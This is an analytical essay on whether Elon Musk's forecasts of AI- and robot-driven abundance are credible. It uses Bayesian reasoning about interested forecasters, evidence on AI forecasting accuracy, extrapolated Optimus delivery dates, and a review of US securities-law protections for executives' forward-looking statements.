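Musk has said much the same outside shareholder meetings, where a sales pitch is natural, including to a British prime minister and to reporters who had asked about something else. Some of his predictions would also be poor advertising for shares. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that he said of saving for retirement, "It won't matter." Anyone who took this seriously would have less reason to buy shares in Tesla or anything else. They would also bear nearly all the risk, because Musk will still be rich if he is wrong, while a person who stopped saving at 45 may be poor at 70.

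### Why an interest is a reason to check

A buyer learns little from a seller's praise, because the seller would praise the product whether it was good or bad. But the praise isn't evidence that the product is bad.

Suppose an investor gives abundance by 2036 a 20 per cent chance before hearing any forecasts. She then hears from an expert with nothing to sell, who would predict abundance 80 per cent of the time if it were coming and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should rise to

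(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50 per cent.

Musk has reasons to predict abundance in either case. If he would do so 95 per cent of the time when it is coming and 90 per cent of the time when it is not, his forecast should move her only to

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 21 per cent.

Musk's interest makes his forecast almost worthless as evidence, but it does not lower her estimate below 20 per cent. It would do so only if he were more likely to predict abundance when it wasn't coming than when it was. She needs other evidence, such as how long the robots' hands last and how many customers renew their leases.

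By the same reasoning, what Musk says against his interest deserves more weight. When he told investors in October that Tesla had to make sure Optimus didn't wear out after a month, he was giving them a reason to sell. He probably wouldn't have said it if the hands were fine, so the remark is better evidence about the robot than his predictions of abundance.

### What Musk said before he had a robot to sell

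Musk already had something to gain from his forecast in November 2023, when he used almost the same phrases in London as he later used at the White House. He had announced both Optimus and xAI by then. This weakens the usual evidence that he believes the forecast, which is that he made it long before Optimus was near production.

An older statement is better evidence, and it suggests that Musk had the idea before he had the products. At a summit in Dubai in February 2017, he said that automation would bring abundance and make almost everything very cheap, and that a universal basic income would probably be necessary. Tesla announced its robot four years later, and he founded xAI six years later. He had some business interest in automation in 2017, because Tesla was selling driver-assistance software, but nobody was valuing the company on humanoid robots.

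Tesla has also spent money on the idea. Kesteloo describes the decision to give car-factory space to Optimus as the clearest evidence of the bet. If Tesla had wanted only a higher share price, it could have just released videos. But Musk owns about a fifth of Tesla, so other shareholders are paying for most of the factory.

Musk also risked his own money in September 2025, when he bought about $1 billion of Tesla shares on the market. The purchase suggests confidence, since he would lose money if the price fell. But someone who cared only about the share price could have done the same. The shares rose by more than 3 per cent on the day the purchase became public, adding over $5 billion to the value of those Musk already held.

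Even if Musk is sincere, his forecasts need checking, because he has a trillion dollars at stake and his interests may have shaped what he believes. Kesteloo notes that Musk once called AI humanity's biggest existential threat and now presents it as a source of liberation. Kesteloo thinks Musk may have changed his view both because the technology improved and because he now owns an AI company. People tend to examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence, even when they are being honest.

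### Whether he is right but early

Lichtenberg quotes an online commenter who wrote that Musk "is often right in the end, but usually about 10–15 years early". The economist Ioana Marinescu holds a more careful version of this view, since she expects full automation but doubts Musk's dates. According to a sympathetic article in Business Today, some of his ambitions have succeeded more convincingly than critics expected, while others remain unfinished. SpaceX lands and reuses its rockets, which many engineers once doubted it could do.

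That record is a good reason not to dismiss Optimus, but it is less relevant to universal high income, where Musk has no comparable record of success. SpaceX's engineers could land a rocket without anyone else having to share the proceeds, whereas income for people without wages depends on Congress, taxes and the owners of the machines.

The best evidence about optimistic AI forecasts comes from Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts were closer but still too cautious. The only people who were too optimistic were mostly the leaders of AI companies, and not by much. Todd found that if they said something would happen in six months, it was sensible to expect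 it in six to 18 months.

Some of the cautious forecasts were wrong by decades. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected this, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his prediction "pure fantasy". Todd had given it a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

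These results weaken the argument for rejecting Musk's forecast on the grounds that he profits from it. Company leaders had the most to gain from high expectations, yet their forecasts were more accurate than those of superforecasters with no company to promote. Company leaders also see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones, so the people with the strongest interest may also have the best information. However, the record covers only 18 months, and a group that is always optimistic will seem accurate whenever progress is fast.

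Todd's main examples are mathematics, coding and AI companies' revenue, and there are good reasons to expect slower progress with robots. A company can copy a better model onto all its computers in a day, but it has to build, test and repair each robot hand. It may also need a new supplier if a gear fails, whereas a failed software experiment uses up some computing time.

Musk's own robot dates nevertheless fit Todd's range so far. In April 2022 he hoped for production in 2023, at most 20 months away. Tesla took 52 months, or 2.6 times as long, to reach several hundred robots a week. In July 2024 he hoped to be producing robots in volume for other companies in 2026, at most 29 months away. If Tesla makes its first deliveries at the end of 2027, they will have taken 41 months, or 1.4 times as long, though first deliveries are a much easier target than high-volume production. Musk looks roughly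 as overoptimistic about robots as other leaders were about AI, but his forecasts cover years instead of months, so the same proportional error means a much longer delay.

In October 2026, Musk expected deliveries to begin in late 2027. If the wait is between one and three times as long as he says, they could begin as late as spring 2030. By the same rule, money would stop mattering between 2036 and the mid-2050s. The commenter's 10 to 15 years would put that between 2046 and 2051, near the middle of the range. But Todd's rule comes from forecasts that looked a few months ahead, and nobody knows whether it holds for ten years. Todd also agreed with most forecasters that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't. The AI progress that surprised people has mostly been in what models can do. There has been much less of it in prices and incomes, which Musk's predicted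 abundance depends on.

Many of Tesla's shareholders would not be satisfied if Musk's predictions came true years late. If they require a return of 10 per cent a year, a ten-year delay reduces the present value of the robot profits by 61 per cent, and a 15-year delay by 76 per cent. A competitor could also use the delay to catch up.

### Evidence that would settle it

Public evidence about machines and incomes would show whether Musk's predictions are right, but the best evidence of whether he believes them would be private.

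| Evidence | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Internal plans with much later dates than Musk gives in public | He is selling |
| Tesla cutting its robot budget while he repeats the forecast | He is selling |
| Tesla still investing after a long fall in its share price | He believes it |
| Customers running Optimus for thousands of hours with few minders, some years after 2027 | He is right about robots but early |
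| Robots working well while the incomes of people without wages stay flat | He is right about robots but wrong about universal high income |
| The robots staying a year or two away, year after year | He is wrong, or so early that it makes little difference |

The last row can be checked now. In July 2024, Musk's date for supplying other companies was up to 29 months away. In October 2026, 27 months later, it was about 14 months away, so the wait had shortened by a little over half a month for each month that passed. At that pace, the robots would arrive around the end of 2028, a year later than he says. Two forecasts are far too few to rely on, and Tesla achieved part of the reduction by promising less. But the date is getting closer, as one would expect if his forecasts are too early rather than simply wrong.

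### How American law treats hopeful executives

Shareholders sometimes sue when an executive's forecast fails, and Musk has faced several such suits. The shareholders usually lose, because a wrong forecast violates American securities law only if it was deceptive.

Forecasts have their own protection in the U.S. Code's *Title 15 § 78u–5*, known as the safe harbour for forward-looking statements. These include projections of a company's revenue, its plans for future products and the assumptions behind them. In a private lawsuit, a listed company or its officer is not liable for such a statement if either of these conditions holds:

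1. The speaker identified it as a forecast and accompanied it with meaningful warnings about what could make the results different. (A statement too unimportant to affect investors also qualifies.)
2. The investors who sue cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false or misleading.

Either one is enough, so an executive who sincerely believes a forecast is protected without any warnings, and on a plain reading, good enough warnings may protect one who doesn't. For spoken forecasts, the speaker has to say that results may differ materially and point to a document that explains the risks. Tesla opens its earnings calls with a notice of this kind. The statute doesn't require anyone to update a forecast, so Musk does not have to announce that a date has slipped.

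Musk gave no such warning in the reported remarks on the driveway, but a shareholder would struggle to sue him over them because he apparently named no product and made no projection about Tesla or SpaceX. "Age of abundance" is also very vague, and courts dismiss claims based on vague optimism, which they call "puffing", because no reasonable investor would rely on it.

Tesla's lawyers used the puffery defence when investors sued over Musk's statements about self-driving cars. Electrek remarked that the company won, but with a judge agreeing that some of Musk's claims were mere puffing. The ruling is embarrassing, but the doctrine applies to individual statements. An investor can reasonably ignore a vague promise and still pay a high price for Tesla because of its factories, engineers and cash.

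According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024), the judge found that most of the statements were protected forecasts, too general to sue over, or not false when Musk made them. The investors appealed, arguing that Musk clearly needed a higher Tesla share price to buy Twitter and that this showed he meant to deceive (Eslinger, 2025, *Musk Lied About Tesla To Fund Twitter Buy, 9th Circ. Told*).

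The Ninth Circuit rejected the investors' case in December 2025. Its decision, *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), is unpublished and generally does not bind later courts. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) explains that the judges read Musk's safety claim narrowly, as saying that a driver using the technology was safer than a driver without it, not that the car drove more safely than a human. The court refused to rehear the case, and Mealey's *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) notes that the investors had not made an adequate case for either falsity or intent. A motive to raise the share price was not enough to show intent.

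An earlier case more closely resembles Musk's Optimus forecasts. In 2017 he and Tesla said the company would soon make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week. Investors sued that October, and Tesla did not reach that rate until mid-2018, about six months late. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* says that factory staff had suggested to Musk that the goal was unreasonable, but the court held in 2021 that such internal disagreement did not by itself prove intent to deceive. Similar warnings from the engineers working on Optimus's hands would probably not be enough either, if Tesla had published meaningful cautions.

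The statutory safe harbour does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so it would not protect the phrase "age of abundance" if SpaceX's prospectus did contain it. SpaceX could still argue that the phrase was too vague for anyone to rely on. The safe harbour also limits only private lawsuits, so the securities regulator can bring its own case.

Claims about the present get much less legal protection than forecasts. In 2018 Musk tweeted "Funding secured" about a plan to take Tesla private, a claim that he already had the money. Investors sued, and the case reached a jury, which cleared him, and an appeals court upheld the verdict, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Gets No-Fraud Jury Verdict Upheld in Suit Over Tesla Tweets* (2024). But Musk and Tesla had each paid $20 million to settle a regulator's case over the same tweets.

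Musk therefore takes a greater legal risk when he describes what Optimus can do today than when he predicts what it will do in 2036. If Tesla releases the video he promised in October and presents the robot as working on its own while a hidden operator controls it, the company could not defend the video as a forecast.
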